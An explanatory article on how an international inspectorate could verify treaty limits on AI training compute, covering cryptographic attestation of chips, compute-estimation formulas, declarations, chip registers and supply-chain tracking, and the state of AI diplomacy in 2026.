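# How an International Agency Could Verify AI Training Rules: Remote Monitoring and On-Site Audits of Data Centres

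## What an international AI inspectorate would check

An international AI inspectorate is a proposed body that would check whether states follow the rules they have agreed on for training AI systems. Writers often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states with civilian nuclear programmes do not divert material to weapons. As of December 2026 no such inspectorate exists, but there are designs for how one (the Agency, for short) could work, and some have been partly tested.

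If two rival states agree to declare every training run above a set size, each wants the other to comply, but each would gain by breaking the rule unnoticed. A state that complies while its rival secretly trains a stronger model may end up worse off than with no agreement at all. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) calls this the major obstacle to any deal on the pace of AI development, because a signatory that cannot check on the others has reason to assume they are cheating and to cheat too. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma and points out that better checking can make new agreements possible. For example, new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

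So A and B each want evidence about the other's data centres. The evidence available depends on how developers train a model.

### How training works, and what it leaves behind

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed scheme of arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the search for good weights, usually starting from random ones. The computers run a batch of examples through the network, measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and make those changes. Then they repeat the process with the next batch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which set out the first detailed scheme for verifying training rules, describes thousands or millions of such updates over weeks or months.

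Each update consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. By Shavit's figures, Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when he wrote, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day, and a projected model with a trillion weights would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is 1.47 million chip-days, or about 4,000 chips running for a year or 49,000 for a month. This assumes that every chip runs at full speed, which real clusters do not achieve, so the true number would be higher, though newer and faster chips bring it down. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would need only ten H100s for a year. An inspectorate could hope to find a run the size of the trillion-weight model's, but it has little prospect of finding one the size of GPT-3's.

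The weights of a large model do not fit into the memory of one chip, so engineers divide them into pieces, called shards, and place one on each chip. The chips exchange results over very fast connections at every update, so each always holds an up-to-date piece of the model. Engineers also save copies of all the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, so that they don't have to restart the run from the beginning after a breakdown. The checkpoints, data order, code, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices) together make up a training transcript. Anyone who repeats the run from that transcript gets nearly the same weights, though small differences between machines prevent a perfect match. An inspector can therefore test a transcript by repeating the run, because a false transcript should produce the wrong weights.

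Training frontier AI takes buildings, power and hardware, and the hardware comes from few suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives this reliance on physical infrastructure and few suppliers as the main reason to verify AI through computing power. Inspectors can count chips and suppliers can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share.

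An outsider can learn much less from the physical traces about what the chips are doing. Shavit observes that training a model for a forbidden purpose requires the same hardware as training one for a permitted purpose, and differs at most in code and data. The same chips also run finished models (inference) and do scientific work such as climate modelling. A satellite image may show one state that another has built an enormous data centre, but not whether an undeclared training run is under way inside. Harack and colleagues therefore give unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and espionage, a limited role here. They place more hope in cooperative verification, in which the state under examination helps to produce the evidence.

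Once a training run has finished, its owner can copy the weights undetected and use them on far more ordinary hardware, so an Agency that arrives late may still establish the breach but can hardly recall the model. A large run also need not take place in one building. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, the Agency cannot limit its checks to the few largest sites.

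### Prover, verifier and covert adversary

The literature uses two terms from cryptography. The prover is the party that must show it has followed the rules, here a state or a company, and the verifier is the party that checks. In the example, A and B are each both prover and verifier, since each wants to show its own compliance and check the other's. If they set up an Agency, it becomes the verifier and both states are provers.

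The difficulty of verification depends on what kind of cheater the verifier expects. Shavit treats the prover as a covert adversary, which may profit from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This is a weaker opponent than one that does not care about exposure, so the Agency only has to make detection likely enough that cheating stops being attractive, rather than make violations impossible. A refusal to cooperate also gives the Agency some evidence of cheating, because a prover that wants to look innocent will not lightly refuse a check it has agreed to. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where such a refusal counts as a sign of guilt.

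The assumption seems reasonable for a state that values the agreement and fears what its rivals would do if it collapsed. It fits poorly for a state that has decided one decisive training run is worth the scandal. The Agency can at best give early warning of such a run, and the value of the warning depends on how much of the run remains.

A prover that cheats covertly can still be powerful. Shavit wants the system to withstand government hacking groups that may attack the hardware, the software and even the supply chain. A prover of that kind owns the building, employs the staff and can open the machines at any time.

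### Evidence that does not give the secret away

B will not simply hand over its weights for inspection, because anyone who holds them has the model. B may also regard its data and methods as commercial or military secrets. Four cryptographic tools let B give the Agency evidence now without revealing its contents.

The first is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one digit of the file gives an unrelated string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string or to construct two files with the same string.

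The second tool is a commitment, which can be a hash that one party hands over in advance. Suppose that on 3 March a chip in B's data centre holds a block of weights beginning 0.12, −0.50, 0.33. The chip computes the hash of the whole block, say 9f3a…, and B gives it to the Agency, which files it. The Agency learns nothing about the weights from the hash. In September it asks B to open the commitment. B produces the block, under whatever protection the parties have arranged, and the Agency or a machine it trusts recomputes the hash. If the result is again 9f3a…, this is the block from March. If B has changed 0.33 to 0.34 to make the block look more innocent, the hash will be different and the Agency will detect the change. In symbols, B hands over *h* = H(*ω*), where *ω* is the block of weights and H the agreed hash function, and the Agency later accepts a block *ω′* only if H(*ω′*) = *h*.

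A bare hash keeps data secret only if the data is hard to guess. If B committed to the number of chips in a hall this way, A could hash every number up to a million and look for the match. The usual remedy is for B to attach a long random number to the data before hashing and reveal both when opening the commitment. Secret weights are much harder to guess. Shavit estimates that even if every weight in a shard were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possibilities.

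A commitment fixes what B said in March but does not guarantee that it was true. B could have hashed a harmless block while the chip was working on something else. The Agency therefore needs to know where the hash came from, which it can learn from the third tool, the digital signature. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a tag for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the tag, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. If each chip has its own key, the Agency can trace a signed hash to a particular chip and detect any change made on the way, because the signature would no longer match.

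Even a genuine chip might run doctored software. The fourth tool, attestation, addresses this by having the device sign a statement identifying itself and the software it is running, typically with a hash of that software. The Agency compares this hash with that of the version it has approved. In Shavit's design, the approved version is firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. It briefly freezes the chip at random moments and hashes the weights in its memory. The moments must be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand.

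Signatures and attestation are reliable only if the private key stays inside the chip, and B owns the chip. Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, but says most such attacks damage the hardware in ways an inspector could later find. Inspectors therefore need to make occasional visits to check the remote records, at least when a state might tamper with the chips.

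### Finding a breach and responding to it

Verification ends with a finding, for instance that B's records don't account for the work of some of its chips. Governments are then responsible for enforcement, which could mean a protest, sanctions, a halt to chip exports or A's withdrawal from the agreement. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, verification can detect non-compliance, deter it, and let a party demonstrate its own compliance. The last use gives an honest B as much interest in a working system as A has, because without one B cannot clear itself of a false suspicion.

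Some designs would prevent breaches as well as detect them. The Board describes an arrangement in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies that rent out computing power check the notification before they grant access. This would also give whoever controls the check some power over the other side's industry, which rival states would presumably find harder to accept than an inspector who only records what he finds.

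A and B could inspect each other without an Agency. The START treaties are a good precedent. Under them, Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Each side then relies on its own experts, and no third party sees the secrets. But the arrangement would cover only A and B. The Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions, and A and B have no right to inspect there.

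Mutual inspection also gives the job to those with the strongest motive to misuse it. The Lowy Institute article argues that a country with leading AI companies might go easy on its own companies or use an inspection to study a rival's methods. It proposes that states without such companies take the lead, Australia first among them. The article is making a case for Australian spending, and it admits that Beijing would hardly regard an American ally as neutral, but its point about incentives does not depend on Australia. An international staff would reduce the problem but not remove it, because each inspector would still be a citizen of some country.

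### From a single paper to a small field

In a 2023 paper, Shavit proposed three measures that work only together. Chips log traces of their activity, owners keep training transcripts that account for the logs, and authorities track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up a secret stock. He described this as a high-level design with open problems, and said the guarantees would have to be weaker if those problems proved unsolvable. Around the same time, Mauricio Baker was drawing lessons for AI treaties from nuclear arms control.

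Surveys followed in 2024. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorted the options by how much access they require. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, compiled *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In 2025 the proposals grew more detailed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described six layers of checking, from features inside chips to whistleblowers. The layers are largely independent, so that if one failed, the others would still work. MIRI also published a draft treaty that would restrict large training runs.

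The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, from the same year, is the most useful for judging how close these methods are to working. It rates rules on data-centre computing as not verifiable if states introduced them immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons, the rating improves only from "very limited" to "limited". One of the report's schemes would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for examining secret material without disclosing it.

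These are assessments of designs, and other experts are more pessimistic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether verification hardware built into chips could work between states. Estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. The agreement among the reports also shouldn't be treated as several independent opinions, because the field is small and its members read each other's work and write together. Harack, Trager, Baker and Scher all took part in the expert roundtable behind the Board's brief, and Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report.

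### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Russia and Brazil signed, but the United States did not (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). More countries signed on 31 July, and by November there were 38 founding members, with China the first to approve the treaty (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

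Inspection is not among the organisation's functions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who has gone through the agreement article by article, lists them as matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, coordinating strategies and technical standards, scientific cooperation, promoting global governance, and working with other organisations. Article 3 also confines the organisation to civilian AI, so a training run by B's defence ministry would fall outside its remit. The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, which may allow the organisation to start quickly but does not make A's most important rival more likely to join.

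Talks at the United Nations have been broader and less binding. All 193 member states were invited to Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Magliveras sees no prospect of this process producing binding law, and no discussion of a treaty to regulate AI.

At a Security Council meeting on 23 September about the risks of the most advanced AI systems, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier AI and check one another's commitments (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). France, which chaired the meeting, wanted common rules and stronger oversight within the UN framework, while Russia said states should decide on controls at the national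 level (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the American representative, Michael Kratsios, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which is separate from limits on training. The Council meeting was a briefing and gave nobody the power to inspect.

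On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Although the Call provides for some outside testing of models, it gives no one the right to enter a data centre and examine what its chips have been used for.

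On the 23rd, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Of these initiatives, this is the closest to the idea of an Agency, but it is still a request, and states would have to agree to grant a right of inspection.

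## Writing checkable rules and declarations

Even a full right of inspection would be of little use unless inspectors had a rule they could apply. Suppose states A and B sign a treaty that forbids both to "build dangerous AI". Inspectors then learn that B has a new model that writes excellent software and can also find security holes in other people's software. A calls the model dangerous, but B calls it a programming tool. The inspectors cannot settle the dispute, because the treaty does not specify what they should measure.

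A checkable rule sets a limit on a named quantity or property, as in "no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP". In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) confine their scheme to rules that the parties can state as measurable properties of models, data and code. They regard the separate question of whether such a rule achieves its purpose as unsolved. A model can stay under a FLOP limit or a test-score limit and still have the ability that the parties feared.

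### Which rules inspectors could check

A limit on total compute is probably the easiest rule to check, because part of the evidence is outside the developer's files. Inspectors can count the chips, work out how long they ran and compare the result with the training transcript.

Rules on training data require more evidence. To check whether a language model's training text contained code for cyberattacks, an example from Shavit, the Agency needs the data itself and proof that B trained the model on this data and not on some other set. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier could check a rule that covers 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but perhaps not one that covers all of it, since a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. A data rule therefore suits the bulk of the training data but is weak against one small dangerous file.

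A rule on method might limit the share of training that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The evidence of compliance is in the training code and settings. To check a rule that requires testing, the Agency would need the model's weights as they stood at the time of the test and a way to repeat the test on them, because a certificate shows only that somebody tested some model. Even then, a pass is only as informative as the test, and Baker and colleagues consider today's tests of risk limited.

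If the rule requires approval, the Agency can compare the approval date with the date of the first training step. A ban is harder to check because no single document shows that B did not train a forbidden model, so the Agency must account for everything B's chips did. Parties can also combine conditions. In one of Shavit's examples, a model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code must not score above a set limit on a chosen test.

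### Calculating the compute of a run

The European Union already has a compute rule. Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model could pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives a formula for the total:

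*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* the utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips actually reach. Suppose B trains a model on 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation, for 90 days. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so

*C* = 10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

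about three times the EU threshold. If B stops after 28 days, the total is 9.7 × 10²⁴ and the run falls just below the line.

B could also get below the line on paper by running for the full 90 days and declaring a utilisation of 12 per cent, which gives 9.3 × 10²⁴. Utilisation (*U*) is the hardest number in the declaration to verify. The Agency can count chips, establish dates and look up peak speeds, but it must rely on B's records for utilisation unless it measures the chips' work itself.

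A second formula offers some protection. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 300 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens comes to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If B declares that model together with 12 per cent utilisation, its two totals differ by a factor of three, and B would have to explain the difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both figures for this reason. The formula holds only for "dense" models, which use all their weights on every token, and a prover could falsify both figures consistently.

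The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. A regulator can tolerate this error, but between rival states it could lead to disputes over every training run near the limit. A treaty would work better if the duty to declare began well below that limit.

The parties must also agree on what counts as training. Developers often train a model on text that another model has written. If this text is not public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all of it, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count all 100. The Commission excludes tests of the model, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of a larger "parent" model from whose outputs the new one learns. These exclusions may be fair to developers, but they would complicate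 an inspector's work, because B would still have to declare the excluded activities to account for all of its chips' time.

### Declarations and the four checks

Baker and colleagues propose that the owners and users of large computing clusters declare which chips they own and what they used them for. They count a cluster as large if it has thousands of high-end AI chips, and an activity as large if it takes as much computation as thousands of such chips can do in several months. They avoid tying the definition to today's leading chip because consumer machines may one day match it.

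The declaration of ownership is essentially a chip register. It is the less sensitive of the two declarations, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. The declaration of use would cover weights, training data, code, records of users' prompts and the model's answers, intermediate results and utilisation. B would submit these secrets only through technology that lets the Agency test them without taking them away.

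Declarations of use would come in stages. Erben and colleagues suggest a first notice three to four weeks before training starts, when the developer has settled how many chips to use. A fuller report would follow after training, and another when the model is final. The first notice would give the planned duration, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model, which is enough to calculate the compute both ways.

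The Agency then has four things to establish, each of which corresponds to a way of cheating:

1. The declared runs took place as described. B might report 28 days for a run that lasted 90.
2. The declared runs obey the rule. B might honestly report a run that lacked approval and hope that nobody notices.
3. The declared chips did no other large job. B might describe one run truthfully and leave out another in the same building.
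4. B has no large undeclared set of chips, whether in a secret data centre or scattered over many small sites.

If all four statements are true, B cannot have broken the rule on a large scale. The Agency needs to establish all four, because B needs only one way to cheat and will choose the one with the lowest risk. Suppose the Agency has a 90 per cent chance of catching a false description, a forbidden run or a hidden job on declared chips, but only a 20 per cent chance of catching a secret data centre. B's risk of exposure is then about 20 per cent, and raising the other figures to 99 per cent would not change it.

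Baker and colleagues also caution that a prover may accept a higher risk of detection if the safer route, such as building a secret data centre, is too expensive. A prover could also split a violation into parts, each too small for the relevant check to detect. To guard against this, they propose a buffer, for instance setting the limit at each check to half of what the treaty allows overall.

Each of their six layers of checking could in principle cover all four checks.

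| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters, such as power meters, show how much work the chips did | Analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
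| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches in confidence | Few or loyal accomplices may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

A second layer helps most where the first is weak. If two independent methods each miss half of all secret data centres, together they miss a quarter. Baker and colleagues expect a capable prover to evade the three technical layers until research advances substantially. The other three layers need little new technology, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on people, and nobody knows how well that would work.

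### MIRI's draft agreement and a lighter alternative

The strictest detailed design is the draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It is meant to stop the development of AI that far surpasses humans at all mental tasks until somebody knows how to make it safe. The treaty limits compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, though Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit the abilities themselves.

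The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, so B's run in the example would exceed the limit by a factor of 31. It also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that already existed when the treaty took effect. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, including all its code and data and an estimate of the compute, and may use only techniques on an approved list. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing before training starts. Runs below 10²² FLOP are unrestricted. To stop developers from raising their allowance by switching to less precise arithmetic, the draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

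The rules on chips follow from these numbers. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could hardly complete a forbidden run. States would have 120 days to submit a register of their larger clusters and would update it at least every 90 days.

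A Coalition Technical Body would do the work of the Agency. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee it. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's director-general could change a threshold at once if delay would endanger security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This would allow the rules to keep up with the technology. However, a medium-sized training run in France or India would need permission from Washington and Beijing, which other states may find hard to accept. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and say the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

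A much lighter treaty would oblige states only to declare large runs. B could then carry out its 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP run as long as it told the Agency, so it would have less reason to hide the run. The Agency would have little need to check whether declared runs obey the rule. It would still have to search for undeclared runs, but these would be larger and therefore easier to find. With the chips in the example, a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 chips, whereas one of 10²⁴ takes about 320. The disadvantage is that A would learn of B's progress without being able to slow it.

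EU law lies between the two. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will, and must also test their models and reduce the risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. It has less power to check developers' compute figures. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act gives the authorities a right to data from cloud companies that could confirm those figures.

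### Are compute thresholds still a good measure?

All these designs assume that more training compute makes a more capable model. Developers have been weakening that link in several ways.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slower rate, developers could match B's model with less than 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over three years, and at the faster rate after about ten months. That range is too wide for negotiators to simply write a timetable for lowering the threshold into the treaty. Barnett and the MIRI draft both conclude that states would also have to restrict research on AI algorithms, because they aim to hold capabilities down for years. But research leaves far fewer physical traces than a data centre, so the Agency would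 be adding a rule that is harder to check than the compute threshold it is meant to protect.

Reinforcement learning and other training after the main run can add a great deal of ability with little compute. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For B's model that would be up to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is tiny by EU standards but could exceed MIRI's separate limit for existing models. The share is growing in some cases. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) doubted that the EU's wording would capture models that owe their abilities to such methods. The Commission's guidelines, published a few months later,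 partly address this by counting all compute that directly changes the weights, but a FLOP used at this stage may still add more ability than one used earlier.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, separates ability from compute more directly. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer that trains a large model, never releases it, and sells a smaller one that stays below the threshold. They say the success of this approach depends on whether the authorities check unreleased models. A treaty on training runs would work better here than a law on products, because the developer would break the treaty as soon as the large model's training passed the limit. The treaty would be less useful against a small model distilled from a lawfully trained large one.

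The most serious objection is that many models now give better answers, with no additional training, if they use more inference by working on a problem for longer or making many attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, looks at the EU's threshold, its revoked American counterpart and Britain's emerging code, and finds that none of them accounts for inference. He suggests, for example, that an ability which would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses a lot of inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, noted that many of these techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, though he also showed a case in which a 10,000-fold increase had not reached it. He suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for models in general, and perhaps 10²⁴ for those whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference.

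*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) lists practical obstacles to limiting inference as well as training. Researchers know less about how ability grows with inference than with training, several parties can split the inference between them, and one system can store results for another to use later. It is hard to say which uses of a model should be counted together, whereas a training run has a beginning and an end. According to Barnett, these obstacles may matter less if a dangerous amount of inference takes a great deal of computing, because it might then be feasible only on large clusters that the Agency already monitors.

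Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and ability has weakened, but know of no better measure available before a model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests of dangerous abilities miss failures that nobody has thought to test for, and that regulators need the power to revise a threshold quickly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes thresholds as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. Ansari, though a critic, also thinks they are useful for this purpose. This argument seems sound for a treaty that requires declarations and tests, but it is weaker for a ban, under which a model that passes the filter gets no further examination.

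The dispute is partly about the purpose of a threshold. Erben and colleagues want to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and since leading developers keep spending more, they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from reaching a given level of ability, so its threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Each time it falls, smaller clusters become large enough for a forbidden run and the Agency has more places to search. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep this up indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

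## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

The Agency can apply a treaty's threshold only to chips it knows about. Suppose B declares five data centres, inspectors monitor all five for a year, and B uses every chip there as declared. If B also has a sixth data centre with 10,000 chips, it can do its 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP run there in 90 days, and the records from the other five will look the same. So A learns very little from monitoring the known sites until the Agency has some reason to believe there is no sixth.

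Watching only the best-known AI companies would also not be enough. Much of the world's AI computing power lies outside them, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware. Many of the public figures on this subject are Epoch AI's estimates.

The Agency could look for undeclared data centres by searching for the buildings or by tracking the chips that go into them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends doing both but relying mainly on tracking chips. Chips come through a narrow supply chain, whereas a covert data centre may be hard to detect, and several small ones may be able to work together as one.

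### A register of chips

A chip register lists every AI chip with its owner and location, much as a vehicle register does for cars. Shavit's scheme of 2023 already depended on tracking of this kind. It has four steps:

1. **Manufacture.** The factory gives each chip a serial number and reports it to the Agency before the chip leaves the building.
2. **Transfer.** Buyer and seller both report every sale, and the owner reports every move to another site. If only one side reports a sale, the Agency knows which chips to ask about.
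3. **Random checks.** The Agency picks serial numbers at random and asks the registered owners to show those chips at the registered addresses.
4. **Destruction.** An owner who scraps a chip hands over the remains or destroys it in front of an inspector. Otherwise "scrapped" would be a convenient entry for any chip that had gone somewhere else.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or in transit. A register would list each chip's serial number and last reported owner, and Megaspeed would have to produce the missing chips or name the buyer.

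Resale makes this harder, because the first buyer may no longer know where a chip is. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a single body know the intended location of every chip, however often it changes hands. The study is about American export controls, but the advice suits a treaty at least as well, with the Agency as that body. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, already provides some of the legal text, in draft rules that would require notification for AI chips.

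### Narrow points in the supply chain

A register is complete only if every factory reports to it. This is realistic for most of the world's chips, because few companies can supply the three things an AI chip needs: an advanced processor, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data), and the advanced packaging that joins them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much of each the leading chip designers use.

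The Agency can also check the factories by counting the components they receive. If a chip takes eight memory stacks and a packaging plant received eight million, the plant should have made about a million chips. If it registered only 900,000, it has to explain the missing 100,000. Some will be rejects, so the Agency would need to know the plant's normal failure rate and see the scrap.

China's own production weakens this arrangement. Huawei now supplies China with more AI computing power, measured by rated speed, than Nvidia does, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. A register that covered only Taiwanese factories and foreign suppliers would miss the largest source of computing power in one of the two countries that matter most.

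Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. But even 1 per cent of Nvidia's output could provide many times the computing power needed for a forbidden training run.

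The Agency would therefore need inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes such visits among its ten methods, to check how many chips a factory makes and whether they meet any agreed design rules. China has built up its chip industry largely to escape foreign control, so opening it to inspectors would be one of the harder concessions to negotiate.

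### Chips already sold

A new register would cover only new chips, so the Agency would also need an inventory of those already in use. Nobody has an exact count. Epoch AI measures the world's stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total above 15 million. In July, the New York Times, quoted in the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*, gave Epoch AI's figure as about 20 million chips in data centres. The first figure is in H100-equivalents and the second is in chips, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year.

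These estimates come from company accounts, analysts and news reports. Most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they include chips that owners have retired. That is accurate enough for studying the industry, but the error could amount to millions of chips, so an inspectorate would need the manufacturers' own sales records.

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how many chips would be missing from an honest first count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates. One starts with the nearly 300,000 chips in indictments and press investigations and scales that total up for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of grey-market dealers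 in China by the number of chips each might sell.

Both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Many of the allegations are also unproven. In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of hardware, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk fall within Epoch AI's range, but this is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI's dealer estimate follows the CNAS method.

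An inventory that accounts for 97 per cent of the world's chips could leave out enough for any training run the treaty forbids. The missing 3 per cent would be 660,000 H100s. Working together at 40 per cent utilisation, they would complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about an hour, though in reality they belong to many owners and no single project has them all.

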